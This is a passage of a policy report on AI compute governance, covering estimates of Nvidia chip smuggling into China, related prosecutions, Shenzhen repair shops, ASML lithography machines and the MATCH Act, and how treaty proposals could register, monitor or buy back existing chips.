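The second calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each handles in a year, usually between about 200 and 12,000. After an allowance for buyers who import chips directly, this gives about 700,000 chips. The combined estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. The table also includes an estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy.

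| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

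The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because they are not all independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI's vendor calculation uses CNAS's method and several of its numbers. Also, two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One is the Super Micro prosecution. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later counted at its sites, but that gap does not show where the chips went.

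If the central figures are right, the number of chips smuggled each year rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their computing power tripled because smugglers moved to newer models. World sales of computing power grew about 2.5-fold a year, so smuggling at least kept pace with the market. Smugglers had little need for old chips. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of the chips they brought in during 2025 were B200s or B300s, then Nvidia's newest models.

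Epoch AI doesn't predict whether smuggling will keep growing. Investigators have broken up several large operations, and the United States has loosened some of its rules on legal sales. The November 2026 rule may push demand for smuggled chips back up because it will hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centers in countries like Malaysia and Thailand, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported.

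### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The largest American case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant is still at large, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

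On October 1, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, over servers worth more than $300 million. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official alleging that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of this technology to the Chinese government. Other cases are much smaller.

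| Case | Scale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro associates | $2.5 billion (alleged) | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million (alleged) | Arrested in October |
| Hao Global | About 1,800 H100s believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s (alleged) | Charges made public in November 2025 |

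Not all of the headline amounts are confirmed deliveries. The Super Micro indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of servers to China, though Epoch AI reads other passages as meaning that at least half of the $2.5 billion got there. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives a total well below $2.5 billion, probably because it counts only the $510 million from Super Micro. In all four cases, someone bought the chips legally from an American supplier and a later holder diverted them, so controls on the first sale alone would have missed the diversion.

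Singapore arrested three people in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China.

Courts are slow compared with how quickly chips become obsolete. According to the indictment, the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023. The court plans to sentence Sun in September 2027, almost four years later, about as long as a chip design typically stays in use for the largest training runs. A conviction may deter other smugglers, but by the time of sentencing, the scheme's first chips will be past their most valuable years.

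### Repair shops in Shenzhen

Nvidia usually replaces chips that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years, but it cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China. Around a dozen small Chinese companies repair them instead, mostly H100s and A100s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. Chinese law allows people to buy, sell and repair these chips, so the shops can advertise openly, although the owners who spoke to Reuters asked not to be named.

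One repair shop had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers where it tested repairs under realistic conditions. Another shop had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, and said it could handle 200 a month. The shops diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, repair fans and replace broken parts.

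People in the business told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. That range is the time to the first serious fault, not the chip's total lifespan, and many chips return to work afterwards. One repair shop charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair. A repaired H100 rented out at the mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour would earn back even the higher amount in about six weeks, before other costs.

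Together the two shops could repair up to 8,400 chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If 2% to 8% of those failed permanently each year, as the Titan supercomputer's records suggest for well-cooled chips, roughly 9,000 to 37,000 would fail a year. Many chips that China bought legally before the bans will fail too. Still, a dozen such shops could plausibly handle a substantial share of the repairs.

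An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was a "nonstarter", technically and economically. But the company has an interest in discouraging the trade, and the repair shops' customers evidently find the chips worth repairing. Semafor's *Nvidia repair work reveals China smuggling* (2025) took the demand for repairs to such old chips as a sign that Chinese manufacturers were still some way from matching Nvidia.

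### Trafficking in nuclear material

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) have no comparable open market, although governments sometimes transfer them under contract and guard. The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material escaped official control. States report to it voluntarily, and by the end of 2025 it held 4,626 incidents, of which 359 involved confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Most of the incidents involve other radioactive material, such as medical and industrial sources. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only about 14% involve nuclear material, and that the number of those incidents has been declining for years.

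Trafficking cases involving material usable in a bomb are rarer still. States reported 12 cases with HEU and 2 with plutonium between 1993 and 2018, according to an IAEA fact sheet (2019). CNAS found more listings for banned chips in one incomplete search of three websites than states reported such cases in those 26 years.

Most of the 14 cases involved grams, far too little for a weapon. A few involved kilograms, and some of the seized material may have been a sample from a larger, unsecured stock. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports latest trafficking statistics*, the sellers usually wanted money and had no buyer lined up. In the early 1990s, many sellers were employees of former Soviet facilities acting alone, and the buyers they found were mostly undercover police or intelligence agents.

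The low count is limited evidence because the database includes only what governments discover and choose to report, and the IAEA says the number of successful sales is unknown. But a trade even a hundredth as busy as the one in AI chips would be hard to miss. Nuclear material comes from a limited number of guarded sites, has no ordinary commercial buyers, and can set off radiation detectors at a border. Companies legally sell AI chips by the million, and a smuggled chip becomes legal to trade once it is inside China.

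### How far repair and resale extend a chip's life

Repair reduces the number of chips lost to failure. If 8% of an owner's chips would otherwise fail permanently each year, 66% still work after five years. If a repair shop can save half of those that fail, 82% do. Halving the loss rate also doubles the number of working chips that a steady leak of chips can eventually sustain. Repair matters less at a 2% loss rate, because 90% of the chips would last five years without it.

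Resale keeps working chips in use and can move them to buyers the controls were meant to exclude. When an American company replaces its chips, the old ones may go on working elsewhere. Export rules then have to cover millions of chips whose first owners no longer care much where they go.

Repairing or reselling an old chip doesn't make it competitive. Suppose an embargoed country bought every AI chip in the world that was more than four years old. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have less than 3% of the world's computing power, and it would pay far more for electricity per unit of work than its rivals. If sales had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have about 20%. Used chips are therefore a modest threat to a country's lead during a boom, but a more serious one after several years of slow growth.

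The used market is a problem for a government trying to keep everyone below a dangerous threshold of computing power, even during a boom. Every chip in the world's stock at the end of 2025 will be at least four years old by the end of 2029. Leaving aside wear, half a percent of those chips would still be enough for a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s.

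## Do chip factories and their machines age as fast as chips?

A country that can make its own AI chips depends much less on stockpiles, brokers and smugglers. Chipmaking machines stay useful far longer than the chips they make, so a factory can still make replacement chips years after its owner lost the right to buy chips or machines. But the machines need constant maintenance, and Chinese factories cannot yet make chips as good as Nvidia's, or nearly as many. Domestic production is probably enough to keep China's stock of computing power from shrinking, but not to make it grow as fast as the rest of the world's.

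### How long lithography machines last

Factories build chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or deposit new material. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, onto each chip.

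The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Netherlands does not let ASML sell to China. Chinese factories use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type. The best of these, immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can print details too fine for one exposure by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns, but this slows production and raises costs.

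A lithography machine has no fixed lifespan, because technicians replace worn parts. ASML's accounts suggest that customers keep machines for a long time. ASML (2026) reported selling 27 used lithography systems in 2025 and 38 in 2024, around one in twelve of the systems it sold. It also earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, from maintaining and upgrading machines customers already owned.

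Old machine designs also stay useful. China has imported about 343 of ASML's immersion machines, according to 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). About 270 are NXT:1980i models, a design roughly ten years old, and another 45 or so are older still. The total comes from import data, so some may no longer be running. Patel and colleagues consider the 1980i perfectly capable of making 7-nanometer-class chips, which include Huawei's current AI chips. An AI chip from the same year as the 1980i would be almost useless for training a leading model today.

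### Equipment purchases before the rules took effect

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Netherlands began requiring licenses for some immersion machines in September 2023 and extended the requirement to the 1980i in September 2024. In the first half of 2024, just before that extension, China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026). China's share was 41% for all of 2024 and 33% in 2025. Based on ASML's total machine sales, those two annual shares come to about €8.9 billion and €8.1 billion.

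In October 2025, ASML (2025) predicted that its sales to China would fall significantly in 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that the company now expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. China's share has fallen faster than ASML's sales there, because ASML is selling more to other customers. The share rose from 14% in the second quarter of 2026 to 23% in the third, when sales to China were about €1.9 billion, a little below the quarterly average of €2.1 billion in 2024 and 2025.

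Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese companies benefited from differences between countries' rules. Japan and the Netherlands often match an American rule six months late or not at all, and in the meantime Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion on it and became the world's fourth-largest customer.

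A stockpile of machines is worth more than a stockpile of parts, because a lithography machine can process wafers for as long as someone can keep it running.

### Withdrawing spare parts and service

To keep a lithography machine running, technicians have to recalibrate it, update its software and replace its laser when it wears out, and a drift of a few nanometers can ruin chips. The Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron have full-time staff inside customers' factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's most advanced factories, but the Dutch and Japanese companies still can.

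A bill before Congress would close this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allied governments 150 days to stop their companies from servicing equipment in listed Chinese facilities and to adopt matching export controls. If they did not, the United States would claim jurisdiction over the equipment because it contains or depends on American technology. Senator Kim's office says the bill targets machines that China cannot make itself, such as immersion lithography tools, and lists all facilities run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT.

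How much this would achieve depends on how quickly the machines would fail. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all of them could be inoperable within a year, but doubts that they would fail so soon. Most of the technicians are Chinese, and factories could hire them directly if ASML left. Parts would be a bigger problem. The lasers usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop these companies from supplying them. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements. Chinese factories could also take parts from some machines to repair others, which should be easier because most of their immersion machines are the same model.

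Suppose a factory makes a million chips in the first year after support ends, and each year a fraction s of its machines fails beyond repair. If output falls in proportion, the factory will make 1/s million chips in total. That is 5 million if 20% of the machines fail each year and 20 million if 5% do. If all the machines failed within a year, the total would be under a million. A service ban could therefore be one of the strongest controls available or a fairly weak one, depending on the failure rate, and nobody has tested one on a fleet this large.

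ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, opposes cutting off service. According to 虎嗅网, he expects that other technicians would soon take over the repairs and that China would keep those skills even if the policy later changed. ASML has a lot to lose. Bank of America estimated that a full ban on immersion sales and servicing could cut its revenue by 14% to 15%. JPMorgan's estimate is 10% of 2028 revenue, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). But the case against cutting off service does not depend on ASML's motives, because a supplier that stops servicing a machine gives up some influence over its owner and, usually, its knowledge of where the machine is and what condition it is in.

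The bill's 150-day deadline would also give buyers time to stockpile. Officials could extend it by 90 days, but only after certifying that the delay was worth the risk of more stockpiling. As introduced, the law would expire after five years, which is about the working life of an AI chip but much shorter than that of a lithography machine.

In early December 2026, members of Congress were trying to attach the bill to the annual defense policy act by year's end. The Dutch government objects to the United States setting Dutch export rules. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also pointed out that Washington wants allies to restrict equipment while letting American companies sell powerful AI chips to China.

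### How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output this year will equal about 23 million H100s.

Chinese chip factories are slow and waste much of what they make. *China AI Chips*, a blog post by the consultancy ChoZan, gives a reported yield of 20% to 40% for SMIC's 7-nanometer process, meaning that most of the chips on a wafer don't work. Competitive factories usually get more than 80%. According to Tom's Hardware, JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

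Low yields are expensive, but they are not what limits Huawei's output. Each Ascend 950 chip uses two 400-square-millimeter dies, and a wafer has room for about 140 such dies. At a 20% to 40% yield, one wafer provides enough working dies for 14 to 28 chips. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A tenth of that capacity would be enough for 1 to 2 million chips a year, before losses in assembly.

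Memory is the tighter limit. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's chip output would fall in 2026 as its stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ran out. If Epoch AI is right, output has nearly doubled instead, largely because the shortage pushed Huawei to use slower memory in half of this year's chips. Patel and colleagues had considered that option but thought such memory unsuitable for leading language models.

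SMIC's older lithography machines limit how good each chip can be. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Its next process should fit only about 20% more. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

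Forecasts for Chinese chipmakers seem to differ widely. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares Huawei's production capacity with Nvidia's. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports a forecast for the Chinese market by the research firm Bernstein, and The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* reports one by Morgan Stanley.

| Forecast | What it compares | Figure |
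|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei's output of computing power with Nvidia's | Under 4% in 2026; about 1% in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* | Huawei's production capacity with Nvidia's | 5.3% in 2025, 2.2% in 2027 |
| Bernstein | Shares of China's AI chip market | Huawei about 50%, Nvidia about 8% |
| Morgan Stanley | Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip demand | 86% by 2030 |

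The forecasts disagree mostly because they measure different things. Huawei can take half of the Chinese market while making a tiny share of the world's computing power, because Nvidia has almost stopped selling there. Market share also doesn't measure unmet demand. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply is still widening.

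The forecasts for later in the decade depend mostly on memory. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where China's capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That would be a huge increase, but still less than Nvidia is making this year.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

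Zhang reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would make China develop competing machines faster. Controls give Chinese manufacturers customers they might not otherwise have won. A company that can't buy from Nvidia will accept a weaker Huawei chip, and a factory that might lose its foreign suppliers has reason to try Chinese tools. SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei set up to copy foreign equipment, has raised $2.8 billion. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* says that export controls have rarely kept a technology from spreading in the long run.

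Patel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the next few years. They calculate that Huawei could produce more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies SMIC could make, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They also note that in trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. China would have had little reason to ask for this if it welcomed the controls as a boost to its own industry.

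Both effects are real, but they apply to different steps of chipmaking. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, so cutting off foreign tools may mostly help Chinese toolmakers. But losing ASML's lithography machines could set back advanced Chinese chipmaking for years. It is hard to say how much of the Chinese effort the controls caused, since Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022 and has itself restricted imports of Nvidia's chips.

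Huawei's announcements fit both views. In September 2026 it brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Lithography machines and centrifuges

A state can acquire a lithography machine once and use it for years, like an enrichment centrifuge, so a single lost machine is more serious than a lost shipment of chips. In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be running in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

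*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, is written with a similar danger in mind. A country could join, build up a chip industry as a member and then withdraw. North Korea's announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty raised the same problem for nuclear technology.

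The products age very differently, though. If a centrifuge plant makes enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon a year and closes after ten years, its owner has enough for ten weapons and will still have it decades later. This is why the loss of Iran's known enrichment plants did not settle what would happen to its uranium. Now suppose a factory makes a million AI chips a year and 8% of working chips fail each year. After ten years the owner has about 7.1 million working chips. If the factory then closes, only about 3.1 million still work ten years later, and all are badly outdated.

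Cutting off a chip factory can therefore still be useful after it has run for years, whereas closing an enrichment plant does little about the uranium it has already made. Chipmaking equipment is also harder to replace than centrifuges. Pakistan and Iran both built their own centrifuges, but China, with far more money and engineers, still relies on ASML's machines to make advanced chips.

### When turnover still limits a country that makes its own chips

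If a country has S chips and a fraction d of them fails each year, it has to make d × S new ones a year to keep its stock from shrinking. To keep its share of a world stock that grows by a factor of G each year, it has to make (G − 1 + d) × S chips that year.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the computing power of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 2% to 8% of its chips fail each year, China needs the equivalent of 40,000 to 160,000 new H100s a year to replace them. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 375,000 H100s, which would be enough to cover the replacements. The 950PR is built around slower memory and doesn't need stockpiled or smuggled HBM. But it is less suitable for work that depends on fast memory, so China's ability to run AI agents could still suffer.

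Keeping up with world growth is much harder. World computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, so China would need to add the equivalent of more than 3 million H100s in 2026 to keep its share. Huawei makes less than a third of that, and other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, compete with it for the same scarce memory. Imports and smuggling would have to supply most of the rest. But if world growth slowed to about 40% a year, China would need only 840,000 to 960,000 H100 equivalents, roughly what Huawei makes now.

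Turnover therefore still puts a country with its own factories at a disadvantage, as long as the world's stock of chips is growing fast and the country's factories are limited to older machines or short of memory. If those factories also depend on foreign technicians and parts, a service ban could make wear matter again, because the country would eventually struggle even to replace failed chips. Neither effect does much to keep such a country below an absolute threshold of computing power. Huawei's 2026 output alone would be enough for 88 clusters, each with the computing power of 10,000 H100s.

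## How could an agreement deal with chips already sold?

Under an agreement, governments could let existing chips age, register them, move them to monitored buildings, buy them back or destroy them. Governments could probably find most of the world's AI computing power within weeks, because most of it is in a fairly small number of large data centers. The last few percent would be much harder to find, and those chips wear out too slowly for governments to rely on waiting.

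### Five ways to treat an old chip

The table's times for registering and gathering chips come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. The treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Option | What inspectors must verify | Cost to the owner | Time |
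|---|---|---|---|
| Leave to age | Nothing about the old chips | None | More than seven years for half to fail, at a 9% yearly loss |
| Register | That the list is complete and the chips are where it says | Paperwork and inspections | 120 days on paper, up to two years for small clusters |
| Gather in monitored sites | The same, plus every move and how owners use the chips | Moving small clusters, and limits on use | Days for the largest sites, up to two years for small clusters |
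| Buy back | That sellers hand over everything and nobody resells it | The use of the chips, in return for payment | As long as it takes to find the chips and agree on a price |
| Destroy | That real, working chips are destroyed and none held back | The chips' full value, unless the government pays | As long as it takes to find the chips |

An agreement could gather chips without confiscating them. Under the draft, large data centers would stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters would send their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The greater burden is the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

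Buying back chips would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each, so ten million would cost $300 billion. Obsolescence should make a buy-back cheaper over time. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, new chips with the same total performance would cost about $135 billion after two years. But if the agreement also restricted new production, old chips would become scarce and their owners could ask for more. The draft suggests that governments also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

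Destroying chips gives other countries the most time to react if someone breaks the agreement. A government that wanted to abandon a treaty could restart idle chips at once. The draft estimates that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the government had destroyed both its chips and its chip factories. MIRI's researchers still chose monitoring, because destroying the chips would also end the useful work done on them.

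### What the main proposals would do

In Shavit's system, a registry would track each chip from the factory by linking a unique number burned into the chip to its owner. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Inspectors would later ask to see a random sample of chips, check the numbers, look for tampering and read each chip's log of its recent activity. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the building could send the chips to a neutral site. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips and 1,000 checks per inspector each year. The IAEA had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

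That estimate assumes the inspectors know about all the chips. Shavit accepts that a training run small enough to fit on chips sold before the registry began could escape notice.

The concern behind MIRI's draft is the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the draft does not rely on newer chips to make the old ones matter less. Each country would have to register its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and update the list every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips and would have to request it 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

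An appendix to the draft sets a timetable for monitoring based on the size of each site. Monitoring would begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those with more than 1,000, and by day 100 at those with more than 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the main text. According to the draft, clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

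The draft treaty lets its governing council cap chip production at a level that replaces aging chips and allows modest growth, on the expectation that chips last only a few years. For a stock of ten million chips, replacements alone would come to 900,000 a year if 9% fail annually, but only 200,000 if 2% do. Owners would therefore have a reason to exaggerate their losses, so inspectors would need to see the failed chips.

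Baker and four co-authors, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They call chips already sold a challenge, but think inspectors could still trace where many of them are and who owns them. Old chips often lack reliable security features, so the report suggests attaching separate devices that measure the chips' power use or intercept the data passing between them. Precise monitoring might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. The proposal targets projects that use thousands of chips for months, so missing some small clusters would be tolerable. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips multiply and algorithms improve, so they see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defenses.

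*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also studies how states could check each other's compliance. According to IAPS, a think tank with two contributors to the report, it examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. For existing chips, the pessimistic case is that a government hides some of the chips it owns, which a voluntary registry cannot rule out.

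### Proposals from the 2026 pacing debate

In 2026 some AI researchers and company employees called for "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI. Several of the resulting proposals would regulate how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. An earlier proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would have those responsible for the hardware report total computation to national and international agencies. Such reports would cover old and new chips alike, so governments would not have to wait for chips with new features.

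Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would add a limit on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. The company keeps its chips and can still earn money from them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Very few old chips would fail in that time. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short and would use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

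Auditors who inspect only known data centers will miss any others. Lifland warns that the obvious way to evade almost any such limit is to do the forbidden work on computing power that nobody effectively monitors. Auditors would therefore still need a count of all existing chips.

Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, it would require security mechanisms on controlled chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that stays in its current foreign data center appears to fall outside that wording. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including regular on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that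 owners could move chips before the auditors arrive unless the visits are random or at very short notice.

### How to count the world's chips

Inspectors could build a baseline by comparing chip counts from different sources. Factories have production records, and chip designers, server makers and distributors have sales records. Inspectors could also use electricity data to find buildings that draw unusual amounts of power, and visit them to see what is inside. MIRI's draft suggests visiting aluminum smelters, which need about as much power as a large data center, to check that nobody has converted one into a data center.

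The basic calculation is:

missing chips = chips made − chips that failed or were destroyed − chips registered

Suppose factories have made 10.5 million chips, which are on average a year old, and owners register 9.7 million. If 2% to 8% fail each year, between about 9.7 and 10.3 million should still work, so the number of working chips missing could be anywhere from zero to about 590,000, even if the factory records and the register contain no errors. Uranium hardly decays, so nuclear accountants don't have this particular problem. Chip failures shrink an old stock but also make it harder to count, because an owner can hide a working chip by reporting it dead. Certified destruction would prevent this in future, but it can't show what happened to chips already thrown away.

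Sales records identify only the first buyer, so they don't help much with smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. China might register some of them, so a baseline might not miss them all, but 3% is a realistic gap to plan for.

Electricity data work best for finding large sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 300,000 of them draw 210 megawatts before cooling, which would be conspicuous in one building. Spread evenly over 300 sites, the chips would draw 0.7 megawatts per site, and the draft does not rely on power monitoring to find clusters that small.

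Inspectors can estimate how many chips the register has missed by visiting sites chosen without consulting it. Suppose they follow up tips and power records and find 5,000 chips, 150 of them unregistered. That suggests the register is missing 3% of chips, with ordinary sampling error giving a range of about 2.5% to 3.5%. But chips are grouped at sites. If the 5,000 came from 50 sites of roughly equal size, each either fully registered or not at all, the effective sample would be only 50, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 8%. The estimate will also be too low if hidden sites are harder to find than declared ones.

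### If 3% are missing

If a count misses 3% of a stock of ten million chips, 300,000 are unaccounted for. If 9% of the working chips fail each year, about 187,000 of the missing ones will still work after five years (300,000 × 0.91^5). At a 2% failure rate, about 271,000 will. Even at the higher rate, that number would take about 36 years to fall to 10,000.

Repeating the training run for Grok 4 would take 10,000 H100s about four years. If the missing chips were all H100s in a single cluster, they could do it in seven weeks. After five years of wear, the remaining 187,000 would need eleven weeks. If training efficiency had tripled each year in the meantime, they could train an equally capable model in less than eight hours.

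Anyone hiding the missing chips would probably split them among several sites. According to the draft agreement, intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But 1,000 H100s could reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days, and 100 could do so in four months. The missing chips would be enough for 300 clusters of 1,000, and after five years there would still be enough for 187.

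How accurate a baseline must be therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A 3% error may be acceptable if only projects that need hundreds of thousands of chips in one place are dangerous, but it is far too large for enforcing a limit of 10^24 operations, which 32 H100s could reach in a year. Better algorithms would make the problem worse, as they do for export thresholds, which is one reason the draft also restricts AI research.

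### Is there time to wait?

Leaving old chips to age is workable if dangerous AI is decades away or will need far more computing power than those chips can provide, but neither is a safe assumption. The draft cites independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. At a 9% yearly loss, 83% of the chips working in December 2026 will still work in December 2028, and 52% in December 2033. Waiting makes more sense for a government that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals, because old chips quickly become a small share of the total.

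Supporters of early registration argue that delay makes registering chips harder. According to the draft, large secret government data centers probably don't exist today, but governments may build them once they see how much AI matters. Shavit points out that the sooner the rules start, the more chips they will cover. A registry is also easier to compile while sellers still have their records and the first buyers still have their chips.

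Others doubt that governments will agree to any of this. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed it conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises technical doubts, warning that well-hidden data centers, for example underwater, or training spread over many small clusters would be hard to find with satellite images and inspections. The paper puts more faith in the many insiders who might talk. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287, without counting the staff who build and maintain data centers. But this safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineers'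 work.

Registration can also be intrusive. Baker and co-authors warn that badly designed verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and MIRI's researchers admit that governments could abuse the monitoring they propose. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let governments check compliance without states or companies exposing their secrets. A list of who owns which chips reveals much less than data on how the owners use them. Baker and co-authors note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

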